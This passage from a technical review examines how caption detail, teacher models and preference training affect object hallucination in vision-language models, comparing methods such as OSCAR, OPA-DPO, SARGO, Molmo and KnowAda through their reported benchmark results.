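- The teacher's own errors. GPT-4V hallucinated in 45.9% of its answers and Qwen3-VL-8B in 60.5% of its AMBER descriptions, so their training texts contain false details too.
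- Practice at short answers. LLaVA-1.5 learned to answer questions from a varied mix of tasks. Fine-tuning only on long descriptions can make it worse at yes-or-no questions even if every description is simple and correct.

Training on LLaVA's own descriptions, which left the AMBER scores almost unchanged, seems to rule out the last of these. But it is a weak control, because a model has little to learn from its own output. If y is a description drawn at random from the model's probabilities π, the average gradient at the start of training is

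Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

so imitation does not push the model in any particular direction. Training on another model's equally simple descriptions would push it towards a new style and might well lower its POPE score.

A better control would keep the same teacher and change only which details it includes. People with the full-size photographs would first remove everything false from Qwen3-VL's descriptions. The teacher would then make two edited sets. In the first, it would replace every detail that LLaVA-1.5 cannot make out with one that it can, keeping the length the same. In the second, it would replace the same number of details at random. Several copies of the student would train on each of the three sets from different random starts, always with the same short questions mixed in. If students trained on the set without replacements make more errors than those trained on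 the first edited set, but only about small or distant things, the narrow claim is right. If they also make more errors about large objects, including on POPE, the broad claim is right too. If all three sets do equal damage, the pilot's result was probably due to length, style or the loss of practice.

### Choosing among the model's own descriptions

OSCAR avoids the stronger teacher by having LLaVA-1.5 write the training text itself. It relies on the fact that the model can often reject an object in a yes-or-no question after inventing it in a description. The method works in these steps:

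1. The model writes a description sentence by sentence, trying several candidates for each sentence, so that the possible descriptions form a tree.
2. For each candidate, the same model answers whether the sentence mentions anything absent from the image. The probability it gives to "No" is the sentence's score.
3. The model continues from that sentence to the end. Software compares the objects in the full text with COCO's labels. If any object is not on the list, the text scores zero. Otherwise the model grades it for logic, fluency and repetition.
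4. The search combines both scores and passes them back up the tree, so an early sentence that tends to lead to later hallucinations loses value.
5. The best and worst descriptions form a training pair, as do good and bad sentences from the same point in the tree.

The model then learns from about 120,000 pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), and the whole process runs three times. For a preferred text y⁺ and a rejected text y⁻, DPO lowers

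−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r = β log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how much the model may differ from the copy. Plain imitation only raises the probability of the training text, while DPO also lowers the probability of the rejected text, so it can teach a model that "mouse" was a bad guess.

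After three rounds, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 mentioned an absent object in 27.6% of its descriptions of COCO images, down from 49.0%. Its POPE score rose from 85.87 to 86.22, and its score on MM-Vet, a general test, rose from 32.5 to 34.6. The 13-billion-parameter version improved more on COCO, from 44.8% to 5.4%, but its MM-Vet score fell from 37.6 to 36.5.

The third step means that OSCAR is not purely self-supervised. One round of training lowered the 49.0% to 32.0%, but only to 45.6% without the score that depends on COCO's labels, and to 44.0% without the model's check of each sentence. The test on COCO images also uses the same object labels as the training, which favours OSCAR. On AMBER, which has its own annotations, the share of the smaller model's descriptions with a hallucination fell from 31.2% to 17.2%.

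These results fit the argument about unseen details, since the student's own descriptions did no harm. But the descriptions that helped differ from LLaVA's ordinary ones mainly because they passed the checks for absent objects. OSCAR's success is therefore clearer evidence for the value of removing false statements than for removing true statements about details the student cannot see.

### Corrections the model can learn from

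Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, give a different reason for staying close to the student's own text. They argue that DPO can hardly learn from a preferred answer that the model would almost never have written. They call such an answer "off-policy" and use "on-policy" for one the model could plausibly have written.

The reason is that the size of DPO's training steps is proportional to σ(r⁻ − r⁺), which starts at 0.5. In an invented example, β is 0.1 and the model gives GPT-4V's version of a description a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰, while descriptions it would naturally write have about e⁻⁶⁰. If the first steps raise the probability of GPT-4V's version to e⁻¹⁴⁰, r⁺ becomes 6 and the factor drops to about 0.0025, even if r⁻ doesn't change. Training on this pair then practically stops, although the model is still extremely unlikely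 to write GPT-4V's version.

Their method, OPA-DPO, adds an imitation stage before DPO. The student first describes the images, and GPT-4V corrects the errors with as few changes as possible. The student then imitates both the corrected texts and the dataset's reference answers, which makes them likely enough under the model for DPO to use. The resulting model becomes the frozen copy π₀. During DPO, further pairs contrast the original image with a distorted one, which discourages the model from ignoring the image. With 4,800 examples, OPA-DPO cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER by a further 13.26% compared with the best previous method, which used 16,000.

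On-policy text can describe things the student cannot see. For example, "a laptop and a mouse" is on-policy for a model that always guesses "mouse", even when it cannot see the mouse. A description of a large red bus that the student can see may still be off-policy because of unusual wording. OPA-DPO's imitation stage may include details the student cannot see, since GPT-4V corrects the student's text and perceives images better than the student does. Keeping the corrections minimal limits this risk because the text stays mostly about things the student mentioned.

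Earlier experiments with the HA-DPO method in *Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) show how much style alone can matter. Models described 2,000 images, and GPT-4 corrected the descriptions using detailed annotations. The first training pairs combined each model's own text with GPT-4's corrected version, so the model could tell the preferred text by its style without learning anything about hallucination. As training went on, its writing became less fluent until it repeated the same word or sentence. The problem disappeared when GPT-4 rewrote both texts in its own style. Plain imitation is less prone to this kind of breakdown than DPO, but the result is a good reason to match style in any comparison of teachers.

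With matched styles, HA-DPO lowered the share of hallucinated sentences from 36.7% to 34.0% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 47.3% to 44.4% in MiniGPT-4. MiniGPT-4's accuracy on POPE's random objects rose from 51% to 86%, while its share of yes answers fell from 99% to 42%. Since a 35-point gain on POPE can accompany an improvement of only three points in descriptions, the fall in the OSCAR pilot may also be weak evidence about perception. Zhao and colleagues' sentence measure does not count omissions, so it cannot show whether the models became more accurate partly by saying less.

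### The price in coverage

Most methods that make a model hallucinate less also make it mention less of what is in the image. The next table gives AMBER scores before and after training. Li and colleagues reran OPA-DPO on newer models and compared it with their own method, SARGO. The DPO row gives Alqahtani and colleagues' results for standard DPO.

| Method | Student | Descriptions with a hallucination | Coverage |
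|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 31.2% → 17.2% | 49.6% → 45.7% |
| OSCAR | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 30.3% → 8.0% | 50.9% → 47.6% |
| DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 35.9% → 25.2% | 51.7% → 49.9% |
| OPA-DPO | Qwen3-VL-4B | 60.8% → 38.5% | 74.2% → 66.6% |
| OPA-DPO | Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.5% → 51.5% | 74.7% → 71.8% |
| OPA-DPO | Gemma3-4B | 54.0% → 43.0% | 68.7% → 65.7% |
| SARGO | Qwen3-VL-4B | 60.8% → 36.7% | 74.2% → 76.2% |
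| SARGO | Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.5% → 40.1% | 74.7% → 76.3% |
| SARGO | Gemma3-4B | 54.0% → 35.6% | 68.7% → 70.2% |

OSCAR reduced coverage by 3.9 points in the smaller model and 3.3 in the larger one, although Chen and colleagues write that it does not compromise descriptive richness. These losses are modest given the large drop in hallucination. OPA-DPO had a less favourable tradeoff on Qwen3-VL-4B, where it reduced coverage by 7.6 points.

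SARGO avoided the loss because its reward counts coverage. The model writes eight descriptions of each image. Software checks them against object labels and lowers the reward of any that cover less than the model's original description. When Li and colleagues removed the coverage term for Qwen3-VL-4B, coverage dropped to 62.3% while the hallucination rate stayed about the same, at 35.3%. When they instead removed the part that discourages short and repetitive descriptions, only 6.8% of descriptions contained a hallucination, but coverage fell to 58.0%.

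The same paper includes a test that holds style and length much more constant than the OSCAR pilot does. The teacher is a copy of the student whose prompt also includes a list of the objects in the image and reference captions. The student writes a description, and training moves its probabilities for each word towards the teacher's. The student thus learns to imitate a teacher that has more information than the student can get from the image, but on text the student wrote itself. The share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination hardly changed, going from 60.8% to 60.3% in Qwen3-VL-4B, from 60.5% to 62.5% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 54.0% to 52.3% in Gemma3-4B. This suggests that such imitation is not always harmful. However, these models can probably see most of the listed objects, so the test may have contained few details they couldn't see.

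The same imitation did harm when combined with SARGO's reward. With the reward alone, 7.2%, 6.3% and 6.6% of the objects the three models mentioned were absent from the images. Adding imitation of the better-informed copy raised these figures to 9.6%, 8.8% and 9.1%, higher than before any training. Li and colleagues suggest that the imitation reinforced words that the reward was meant to suppress.

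## When richer captions help

If captions do harm because they describe more than the student can perceive, the harm should shrink as the student's perception improves, even with the same captions. And if training can improve perception, rich captions might do more good than harm. There is evidence for both, including well-known models that improved when trained on longer captions.

### The same captions with a sharper image

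Zhai and colleagues varied LLaVA's input resolution but kept its training captions the same. Besides the 13-billion-parameter runs described earlier, they tested the 7-billion-parameter model at 336 pixels and with a sliding window. For the sliding window, they padded each image to 672 by 672 pixels, cut it into nine cells of 224 by 224, encoded each cell separately and joined the results. This gives the language model 2,304 vectors per image instead of 256.

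| Model and input | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Coverage | Objects per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 224 pixels | 82% | 25.3% | 33.6% | 9.3 |
| 7B, 336 pixels | 79% | 18.9% | 36.0% | 9.2 |
| 7B, sliding window | 72% | 18.7% | 36.9% | 8.7 |
| 13B, 112 pixels | 79% | 21.7% | 32.0% | 9.1 |
| 13B, 224 pixels | 74% | 19.3% | 32.8% | 9.2 |
| 13B, 336 pixels | 64% | 16.0% | 33.4% | 8.9 |

The first row comes from the paper's other tables. In the sliding-window table, the 224-pixel row has the same numbers as the larger model's 112-pixel row, which looks like a copying error.

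Hallucination fell and coverage rose in both models, consistent with the argument. The small model named about 2.4 absent objects per caption at 224 pixels and 1.6 with the window. But nearly all of its improvement in CHAIR-I came from the increase to 336 pixels, and the window lowered the score by only another 0.2 points. The window may have added little because objects that straddle two cells are hard to recognise, or because the remaining errors have little to do with resolution.

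For the 112-pixel run, the researchers shrank each image to 112 pixels and then enlarged it back to 224. The model therefore received as many vectors as in the 224-pixel run, and only the blur differed. Removing the blur lowered CHAIR-S by 5 points. Moving to 336 pixels lowered it by 10, but that run also used a different version of CLIP and more than twice as many vectors.

Using a larger language model had mixed effects. InstructBLIP's CHAIR-I was 22.3% with a 7-billion-parameter language model and 16.7% with a 13-billion-parameter one. LLaVA's CHAIR-I fell by about as much when its input resolution rose from 112 to 336 pixels. Increasing LLaVA's language model from 7 to 33 billion parameters lowered CHAIR-I from 25.3% to 21.8%, but CHAIR-S stayed at 82% and coverage fell by two points. Zhai and colleagues concluded that the language model is not the main factor, which fits the LLaVA results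 better than the InstructBLIP results.

These runs sharpened the test images too, so they can't isolate the effect of training. *Molmo and PixMo* includes an experiment that partly separates the effects of sharper training images and sharper test images. Molmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, receives each image as a small overview plus several overlapping close-up crops. A version trained and tested with four crops averaged 71.0% on 11 benchmarks. Testing it with 12 crops raised the average to 74.1%, and a version both trained and tested with 12 crops reached 74.9%. So about four fifths of the gain came from sharper test images. Part of the rest comes from the counting tasks, on which the version trained with four crops was still tested with four.

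By this measure, learning from long captions with a blurrier view of the images did little lasting harm, but the benchmarks test question answering. The researchers tested captioning only with the same number of crops as in training, because a mismatch can itself cause errors. On one counting test, the score of a model trained with 12 crops fell from 85.2% to 73.9% when it received 36, then recovered after brief training with 36. Blurring images as Zhai and colleagues did would avoid changing the number of crops. Researchers could train one copy of a model on blurred images and another on sharp ones, with the same captions, then briefly train both on sharp images with simple captions before testing. If training on details the model can't see does lasting harm, the copy that started with blurred images should still hallucinate more.

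### GPT-4V's captions in LLaVA's training data

In *ShareGPT4V*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) worried instead that short captions covering only the main objects hold models back. They had GPT-4V write 100,000 captions averaging 942 characters, about 50% longer than the detailed descriptions in LLaVA-Instruct. In the prompts, they asked for colours, counts, exact positions and any text, but also told GPT-4V to describe only what it could determine confidently. For landmarks, they included information that might identify the place.

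In the first experiment, the researchers replaced the 23,000 detailed descriptions in LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning set with the same number of GPT-4V captions. This changed only 3.5% of the set, and the encoder stayed frozen. The 7-billion-parameter model still improved on MME's perception questions and on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMBench and SEED-Bench. The old descriptions, from LLaVA-Instruct, were written without access to the images, so the new captions were probably more accurate as well as longer, and either difference could explain the gain.

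For the second experiment, they trained a captioning model, Share-Captioner, on the GPT-4V captions and had it describe 1.2 million images. In pretraining, the stage before instruction tuning, they trained the connector, the language model and the second half of the encoder on these new captions. They also tried other choices for the encoder. All rows of the next table except the first include the GPT-4V captions in fine-tuning.

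| Pretraining | MME perception | MMBench | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5's own, original fine-tuning set | 1,510.7 | 64.3 | 66.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5's own | 1,542.1 | 66.8 | 66.7 |
| 1.2 million captions, encoder frozen | 1,515.2 | 66.6 | 68.1 |
| 1.2 million captions, half the encoder trained | 1,567.4 | 68.8 | 69.7 |
| 1.2 million captions, whole encoder trained | 1,545.7 | 68.5 | 69.2 |

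With a frozen encoder, the 1.2 million captions helped only on SEED-Bench. The MME score was lower than without them, and the MMBench score hardly changed. When half the encoder was also trained, all three scores rose. One would expect this pattern if the captions mention details that the original encoder leaves out but can learn to include. The comparison with LLaVA-1.5's own pretraining is inexact because that stage uses different images and a different recipe, but the last three rows differ only in how much of the encoder was trained.

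The paper's cleanest test of caption richness compares two sets of captions for the same 558,000 images, with the same training for both. Replacing BLIP's short captions, which average 54 characters, with Share-Captioner's long ones raised the model's score from 1,521.6 to 1,539.8 on MME perception, from 66.2 to 68.3 on MMBench, and from 66.9 to 68.9 on SEED-Bench. On these benchmarks, the benefit of the extra detail outweighed any harm.

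None of the paper's 11 benchmarks measures how often the model makes things up in free-form descriptions. One includes requests for detailed descriptions, and the finished model beat LLaVA-1.5 on it by 72.6 to 63.4, but that score combines description with conversation and reasoning. The captions give some reason for concern. In one printed example, GPT-4V's caption describes the spectators at a baseball game as engrossed but adds that their faces are too blurred to make out their expressions. Share-Captioner's caption describes their "eager anticipation" without that caveat.

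### Molmo's spoken descriptions

PixMo-Cap's annotators answered seven questions about each image in their recorded descriptions, covering counts, written text, positions, subtle details and the background. The captions should therefore contain many details that a small model misses. Molmo's pretraining used only these captions and the raw transcripts of the recordings, and trained every part of the model, including the encoder.

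To score Molmo's own captions, the researchers collected about 1,500 new images with up to six spoken descriptions each. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, splits a generated caption into separate statements and judges whether each is consistent with those descriptions. The share that passes is the precision. Recall is the share of the annotators' statements that the caption matches. The final score, cap F1, is

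F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Detailed captions used in training | cap F1 | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| none | not measured | 74.9 |
| PixMo-Cap, 89,000 images | 49.6 | 75.5 |
| PixMo-Cap, 178,000 images | 51.6 | 76.3 |
| PixMo-Cap, all 712,000 images | 54.1 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o's captions of the PixMo-Cap images | 52.9 | 77.5 |

More captions gave better descriptions and somewhat better answers. Human raters preferred the standard model to the version without PixMo-Cap in 65% of comparisons, excluding ties. GPT-4o's captions worked about as well as the human ones, and raters slightly preferred the resulting model. But training on 158,000 images with GPT-4V and GPT-4o captions from the ShareGPT4V project and its successor gave a benchmark average of 74.9, the same as with no detailed captions. The researchers attribute the difference to PixMo-Cap's more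 varied images and to improvements in GPT-4o.

Unlike ShareGPT4V's benchmarks, cap F1 penalises invented details in free descriptions, but it combines them with omissions in a single score. An F1 of about 54 could mean 80% precision and 41% recall, or 60% and 49%, and the paper does not give precision separately for each set of captions. It also does not test a model trained on short captions of the same images, a comparison that ShareGPT4V does include.

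Two of Molmo's training techniques are relevant to guessing. The first is a length hint, a number included in the prompt for 90% of the caption examples that roughly indicates how long the caption should be. At test time, a low number makes the model mention fewer things but can make it more accurate, because it keeps to prominent parts of the image that are easier to understand. In the laptop example, a model trained this way could learn to stop after the laptop when the hint is low and to name the small object only when the hint is high. It would still be guessing when it named the small object, but users could choose how much detail to risk. Adding the hint raised cap F1 from 53.0 to 54.1.

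The second technique is a form of dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's internal signals during training. Molmo's developers applied it only where the language model processes caption words, leaving the image vectors intact. This makes earlier words less reliable for predicting the next one, which encourages the model to use the image. Cap F1 was 53.1 without dropout in pretraining, 53.7 with ordinary dropout and 54.1 with text-only dropout. The researchers suggest that text-only dropout may reduce hallucination. It targets the tendency behind the broad claim, which is to follow the text instead of the image, but a one-point gain doesn't show how strong that tendency was.

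Molmo also shows how much a model can learn from captions about using an encoder's output. The researchers replaced CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images. After pretraining on PixMo-Cap, this version reached a cap F1 of 53.2, less than a point below the standard model's score. The model evidently learned from captions most of what it needed to turn DINOv2's vectors into words.

### How newer open models make their captions

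Models now write much of the descriptive text that other models train on. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team fine-tuned its Qwen2.5-VL-32B to write new captions for images from the web. The captioner also receives each image's original text, and its captions are meant to be more comprehensive and fine-grained. *BLIP3-KALE* (Awadalla, Xue and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes adding facts from web text to detailed captions. It presents a dataset of 218 million image-text pairs and reports gains on vision-language tasks. Web text can prevent mistakes about what a picture shows, but it can also supply names and places that nobody could work out from the pixels, and a model trained on these captions can't see those details at any resolution.

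The Qwen team removed near-duplicate captions and added images of kinds that were scarce. It checked some data more strictly. Models wrote 6 million captions for scientific diagrams, and a separate step used models to verify them. For fine-tuning, reward models scored answers partly on whether they interpreted the image correctly. The team also discarded mathematics problems that a text-only model could solve. A similar filter for captions could identify details that a model can guess from the rest of the text. In its account of the caption data, the team doesn't compare richer captions with plainer ones, and it states its aims as detail, fluency and variety.

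After a short first stage, Qwen3-VL's training updates the encoder along with the rest of the model, which also accepts images at varying resolutions. Both should narrow the gap between what captions describe and what the model can perceive. In the AMBER tests reported earlier, the 8-billion-parameter version covered far more of each image than LLaVA-1.5 did, with almost the same error rate per object. This is only weak evidence about the effect of captions, because the two models differ in nearly every other way too.

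*Molmo2* extends spoken captions to video. Annotators describe short clips aloud, and a text-only model tidies the transcripts. Molmo then captions individual frames to add small details the annotators missed, and a language model merges everything into one text. The merged captions average 924 words per video. Molmo2 receives two frames per second, each as a single crop. If Molmo captioned the frames with its usual close-up crops, it saw them in more detail than Molmo2 does, and the merged captions could contain details Molmo2 cannot see, even though a closely related model supplied them.

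### Rewarding captions for what they tell a reader

Reinforcement learning can keep captions detailed without training the student to copy a stronger model's words. In *CapRL* (2025), the student writes its own caption, and a language model answers questions about the image using only that caption. Better answers give the caption a higher reward. The method made Qwen2.5-VL-3B comparable to a 72-billion-parameter model on a test of how informative captions are. The researchers then used the trained model to caption 5 million images, and pretraining on these captions improved results across 12 benchmarks. A 3-billion-parameter captioner may suit small students better than a large one because it probably detects fewer details that they cannot.

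*CapRL++* (2026) applies the same idea to images and video, using multiple-choice questions. The student writes several captions for each input, and training favours those that score well compared with the others. The paper argues for this reward over having a model grade captions directly, because the grader would have biases that the student could exploit by writing too much or too little.

However, question answering can reward guesses too. In the laptop example, suppose the answer choices are a mouse, a cup and a phone. If the caption leaves the object out and the reader picks at random, the answer is right a third of the time. If the caption always names a mouse, the answer is right 60% of the time. Training would therefore favour naming a mouse over leaving the object out, unless the reward also included a large enough penalty for false statements. Without such a penalty, an invented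 detail that no question covers wouldn't lower the reward.

*RubiCap* (2026) uses a separate list of criteria for each image. Several vision-language models describe the image, and the method turns the points they agree on and the weaknesses in the student's own caption into specific checks for a language model to apply. In blind rankings, the 7-billion-parameter RubiCap came first more often than models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and it had the highest accuracy and the lowest penalty for hallucination. This is good evidence that a small model can write detailed captions without hallucinating more than larger ones. But a weakness in the caption could be something the student overlooked or something it cannot see, and checking for a detail it cannot see would again reward guessing.

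### Why the same captions can help and harm

The studies seem to conflict partly because they measured different things. Suppose neither of two students can see the object, but one has learned to always guess "mouse" and the other never learned the association. The guessing student does better on a multiple-choice benchmark, for the same reason that it earns more reward from CapRL's questions, but worse on a test of hallucination in free descriptions. Such guesses could account for some of ShareGPT4V's gains, but they can't easily explain why training half the encoder helped so much.

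The models also had different opportunities to improve their perception. ShareGPT4V and Molmo trained their encoders on hundreds of thousands of captioned images or more, whereas the OSCAR pilot used at most 10,000 descriptions. A few thousand examples may be enough to teach a student model how much detail to write, but not how to perceive that detail. But even SVIT's 2.4 million examples did not prevent LLaVA's collapse on POPE, perhaps because LLaVA's encoder stayed frozen.

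The rest of the training mix probably matters too. GPT-4V's captions made up 3.5% of LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning set. Molmo's fine-tuning drew 3.2% of its examples from PixMo-Cap and included about 359,000 requests to point at something that wasn't in the image, which teach a model to reject a false premise. The OSCAR pilot trained on descriptions alone. Adding its 10,000 descriptions to LLaVA-1.5's original 665,000 examples, where they would make up about 1.5% of the total, would show how much of the damage came from the descriptions' content and how much from training on nothing else.

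## Cutting captions down to what the model can see

If training captions cause hallucination by including details a model can't see, removing those details should reduce it, even when the captions are accurate. KnowAda, designed by Yanuka and colleagues, questions each student about every caption before training and edits out what that student gets wrong, much as Recall Rewrite does for text models. Two of the three students tested made far fewer false statements after training on the edited captions. They also wrote much shorter descriptions, and a control experiment in the same paper suggests that saying less accounts for most of the improvement.

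### Questioning the model about each caption

Yanuka and colleagues presented KnowAda at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in April 2025, after releasing it in November 2024. It works in five steps:

1. Gemini 1.5 Flash reads a caption and writes questions that the caption answers, about 13 for a typical DOCCI photograph. For the monorail picture, it asks what kind of vehicle is visible and how many limousines are parked under the track.
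2. The student looks at the image and answers each question ten times, with some randomness.
3. Gemini compares each answer with the caption and grades it from 1 (wrong) to 3 (fully correct).
4. KnowAda calculates the difficulty of each question and marks it as unknown if the difficulty is above a threshold T.
5. Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrites the caption so that it no longer answers the unknown questions, and keeps the rest as close to the original as possible.

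The difficulty of a question is the share of wrong answers:

difficulty = wrong answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

The student answers "monorail" six times out of ten, so the difficulty of the first question is 0.4. It gives the right number of limousines four times, so the difficulty of the second is 0.6. At T = 50%, only the number of limousines is unknown. At T = 70%, both details are known under the formula, because neither difficulty exceeds 0.7. Yanuka and colleagues describe both as unknown in the paper's text, which must be a slip, because elsewhere they equate T = 100% with the original captions, and their sample outputs get shorter as T falls.

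In the main experiments, T was 20%, so three wrong answers out of ten were enough to remove a detail. Even the word "monorail" would be removed, although the student gets it right more than half the time. At this threshold, LLaVA-1.5-7B failed an average of 6.3 questions per human-written caption, about half of the total. Rewriting shortened these captions from 122 words to 81.

KnowAda often replaces a detail with something vaguer instead of deleting it. "Three limousines" becomes "vehicles", and the Sahara hotel becomes a hotel with text down its side. In the laptop example, this would mean writing "a laptop and a small object" in all 100 captions. A student trained on those captions would write the same thing and be right every time.

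This only works if the questions reveal that the student cannot see the object. As with HalluciDoctor, the student can pass the test by guessing correctly. The researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.4, which makes a model favor its most likely answers even more. At that setting, the student in the laptop example would answer "mouse" about 87% of the time instead of 60%, so KnowAda would usually keep the mouse in the caption when the guess is right.

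Each student also needs its own captions, because only about half of the unknown questions were the same for all three students. Testing a new student takes about 130 answers per image.

### Scoring one statement at a time

To score a student's descriptions, Gemini splits each one into short statements and compares them with the human-written caption. The caption may support a statement, contradict it or do neither. If the student writes that at least four ducks are visible but the caption describes one, the statement counts as a contradiction. A remark about a tranquil atmosphere usually counts as neither.

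People also rated each trained model's descriptions of 20 images, about 175 statements per model. Three raters judged each statement against the image, and the majority decided its label. Gemini's labels agreed fairly well with the raters' labels (a correlation of 0.73 for models trained on human captions and 0.67 for models trained on Gemini's captions).

The paper's formulas for two scores contradict its verbal definitions. It defines contradiction precision as the chance that a statement in the generated description is false, but the formula divides by the number of statements in the reference caption. The formula for contradiction recall has the opposite mistake. The verbal definitions fit the results, because the human-rated shares of true and false statements add up to 100% in almost every row. In the figures below, contradiction precision is therefore the share of a model's statements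 that are false.

### Fewer false statements, and fewer true ones

Yanuka and colleagues fine-tuned three student models on DOCCI photographs. The captions were either human-written or Gemini's, and each set was used both before and after KnowAda's edits. PaliGemma is a 3-billion-parameter model from Google, and TinyLLaVA is a smaller relative of LLaVA. The table gives human ratings. Its fourth and fifth columns give the number of statements per 100 statements in the reference captions, so the fifth is coverage.

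| Student | Captions | Contradictions | False statements | True statements | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | human | 33.4% → 17.1% | 33.2 → 11.2 | 48.1 → 31.8 | 109 → 55 |
| TinyLLaVA | human | 51.8% → 34.5% | 38.8 → 12.5 | 31.4 → 22.5 | 100 → 53 |
| PaliGemma | human | 20.4% → 18.3% | 14.9 → 13.6 | 43.2 → 38.9 | 62 → 65 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Gemini | 19.3% → 15.8% | 16.2 → 9.3 | 65.3 → 47.4 | 79 → 54 |
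| TinyLLaVA | Gemini | 52.1% → 34.0% | 45.0 → 22.2 | 40.8 → 40.9 | 71 → 51 |
| PaliGemma | Gemini | 19.0% → 18.4% | 15.5 → 13.0 | 67.8 → 61.2 | 72 → 54 |

The best result is TinyLLaVA's with Gemini's captions, where false statements halved and coverage stayed the same. With human captions, LLaVA's contradiction rate also halved, but the model lost a third of its coverage. With Gemini's captions, LLaVA made 6.9 fewer false statements but also 17.9 fewer true ones, a loss that outweighs the gain for most users.

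PaliGemma's contradiction rate barely changed with the edited captions. With about 175 statements per model, chance could easily produce differences of two to four points. PaliGemma was also the only student whose descriptions did not get shorter with the edited human captions. With the unedited human captions, it contradicted the image less often than LLaVA, even though it took smaller images (224 pixels against 336), but it also wrote much less. With Gemini's captions, the two models wrote about the same amount and had almost the same contradiction rate.

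The automatic scores were more favourable to KnowAda than the human ratings. By Gemini's count, PaliGemma's contradictions fell from 38.9% to 32.4% with the edited Gemini captions, but human raters found little change. This discrepancy matters because a larger test, with 95,000 PixelProse captions, has only automatic scores. PaliGemma's contradictions fell from 44.1% to 35.0% in that test, while its coverage hardly changed (38.4% to 38.2%). If human raters confirmed this result, it would be good evidence that a model can hallucinate less without covering less.

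### Removing details at random

Yanuka and colleagues also ran a control for LLaVA-1.5-7B with the human captions. They followed the KnowAda procedure but removed randomly chosen information instead of information the model did not know. All the scores in the next table come from automatic evaluation.

| Training captions | Contradictions | Coverage | Words in the model's descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
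| original | 47.2% | 33.7% | 109 |
| random details removed | 34.7% | 23.9% | 55 |
| unknown details removed | 33.7% | 25.8% | 55 |

Removing the details unknown to the model, as KnowAda does, reduced contradictions by 13.5 points. Removing details at random reduced them by 12.5 points and lost about two more points of coverage. The researchers take this as evidence that unknown information in captions is a problem. The scores slightly favour KnowAda, but they are much stronger evidence that a model trained to say less makes fewer mistakes, whichever details the training captions leave out.

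The random-removal control needs careful interpretation because it also removes unknown details. About half of the details were unknown to LLaVA, so deleting 6.3 of 13 at random would remove about three unknown ones and three known ones. If only unknown details did harm, and each did the same amount, random removal should have achieved about half of the improvement and left contradictions at around 40.6%, but they fell to 34.7%. Assuming equal effects within each group, removing an unknown detail lowered the contradiction rate by 2.1 points and removing a known one lowered it by 1.8.

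Contradictions become more common towards the end of a description, so shorter descriptions, such as those that stop after 55 words, can be more accurate per statement. A model may also mention the most obvious things first.

How the captions are shortened also matters. The researchers tried deleting whole sentences and asking Gemini to simplify the captions, and both gave a worse balance of accuracy and coverage than KnowAda. KnowAda's advantage is more likely to come from deleting single details while keeping the objects they belong to than from picking the right details, since a version that deleted single details at random did nearly as well. Deleting a whole sentence can remove a large, clearly visible object.

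The control may also underestimate the harm from unseen details. At T = 20%, the model usually gets many of the "unknown" details right, and it gets some of the "known" ones right only by luck. Both errors make KnowAda's deletions more like random ones. With T at 80%, KnowAda would remove only details that the model gets wrong at least nine times out of ten, so a comparison with random deletions would be more informative.

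A convincing replication would repeat each training run several times, since the one-point difference could come from random variation between runs. It would also include human ratings and a third set of captions in which Gemini removes the same number of details, but only ones the student can see. If unseen details are harmful in themselves, the student trained on this set should hallucinate more than the other two. Raters would also need to sort the errors by whether the student could have seen what it got wrong.

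Without any new training, researchers could compare the first 55 words written by the model trained on the original captions with the KnowAda model's descriptions. If the contradiction rates are about the same, most of KnowAda's benefit comes from stopping earlier.

### Marking the guesses

Zhai and colleagues tried to make guesses recognisable instead of removing them. They think inferring an object from its context can be useful. For example, if a robot sees a paw reaching under a door, it should assume there is a cat on the other side and not push the door.

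To build the training captions, the researchers used RAM, an image-tagging model, as a stand-in for what a vision encoder can detect. They ran it on the COCO images behind LLaVA's 23,000 detailed descriptions and labeled each object from COCO's lists as grounded if RAM found it and omitted if it didn't. They put square brackets around the omitted objects in LLaVA's descriptions and fine-tuned LLaVA on the result. They then had each model describe 100 new images and scored the objects inside and outside the brackets separately.

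| Model | Objects scored | Objects per caption | Wrong | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B, original captions | all | 9.31 | 25.3% | 33.6% |
| LLaVA 7B, bracketed captions | in brackets | 1.66 | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| LLaVA 7B, bracketed captions | outside brackets | 7.63 | 17.1% | 37.6% |
| LLaVA 13B, original captions | all | 8.92 | 16.0% | 33.4% |
| LLaVA 13B, bracketed captions | in brackets | 1.30 | 62.3% | 19.9% |
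| LLaVA 13B, bracketed captions | outside brackets | 7.23 | 11.6% | 34.7% |

COCO's annotators had marked every bracketed object in the training captions as present in the image. Yet when the trained models put an object in brackets, it was scored as absent 64% of the time. False details in the training captions cannot easily explain this result, but the narrow claim predicts it. The true rate may be somewhat lower, because annotators often miss small objects and the scoring would then count a correct mention as wrong.

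The brackets did not make the models name fewer absent objects. Counting mistakes inside brackets, the smaller model named about 2.37 absent objects per caption, compared with 2.36 before, and the larger model's number rose from about 1.4 to 1.7. Zhai and colleagues report that the smaller model's hallucination rate fell from 25.3% to 14.0%, but their appendix shows that the 14.0% leaves out mistakes inside brackets while still counting the bracketed objects in the total.

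The training made it easier for readers to tell which objects to doubt. With the smaller model, 17% of objects outside the brackets were wrong, compared with 64% of those inside. In a later check with LLaVA-1.5 13B, the error rate outside the brackets was 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for all objects before the training.

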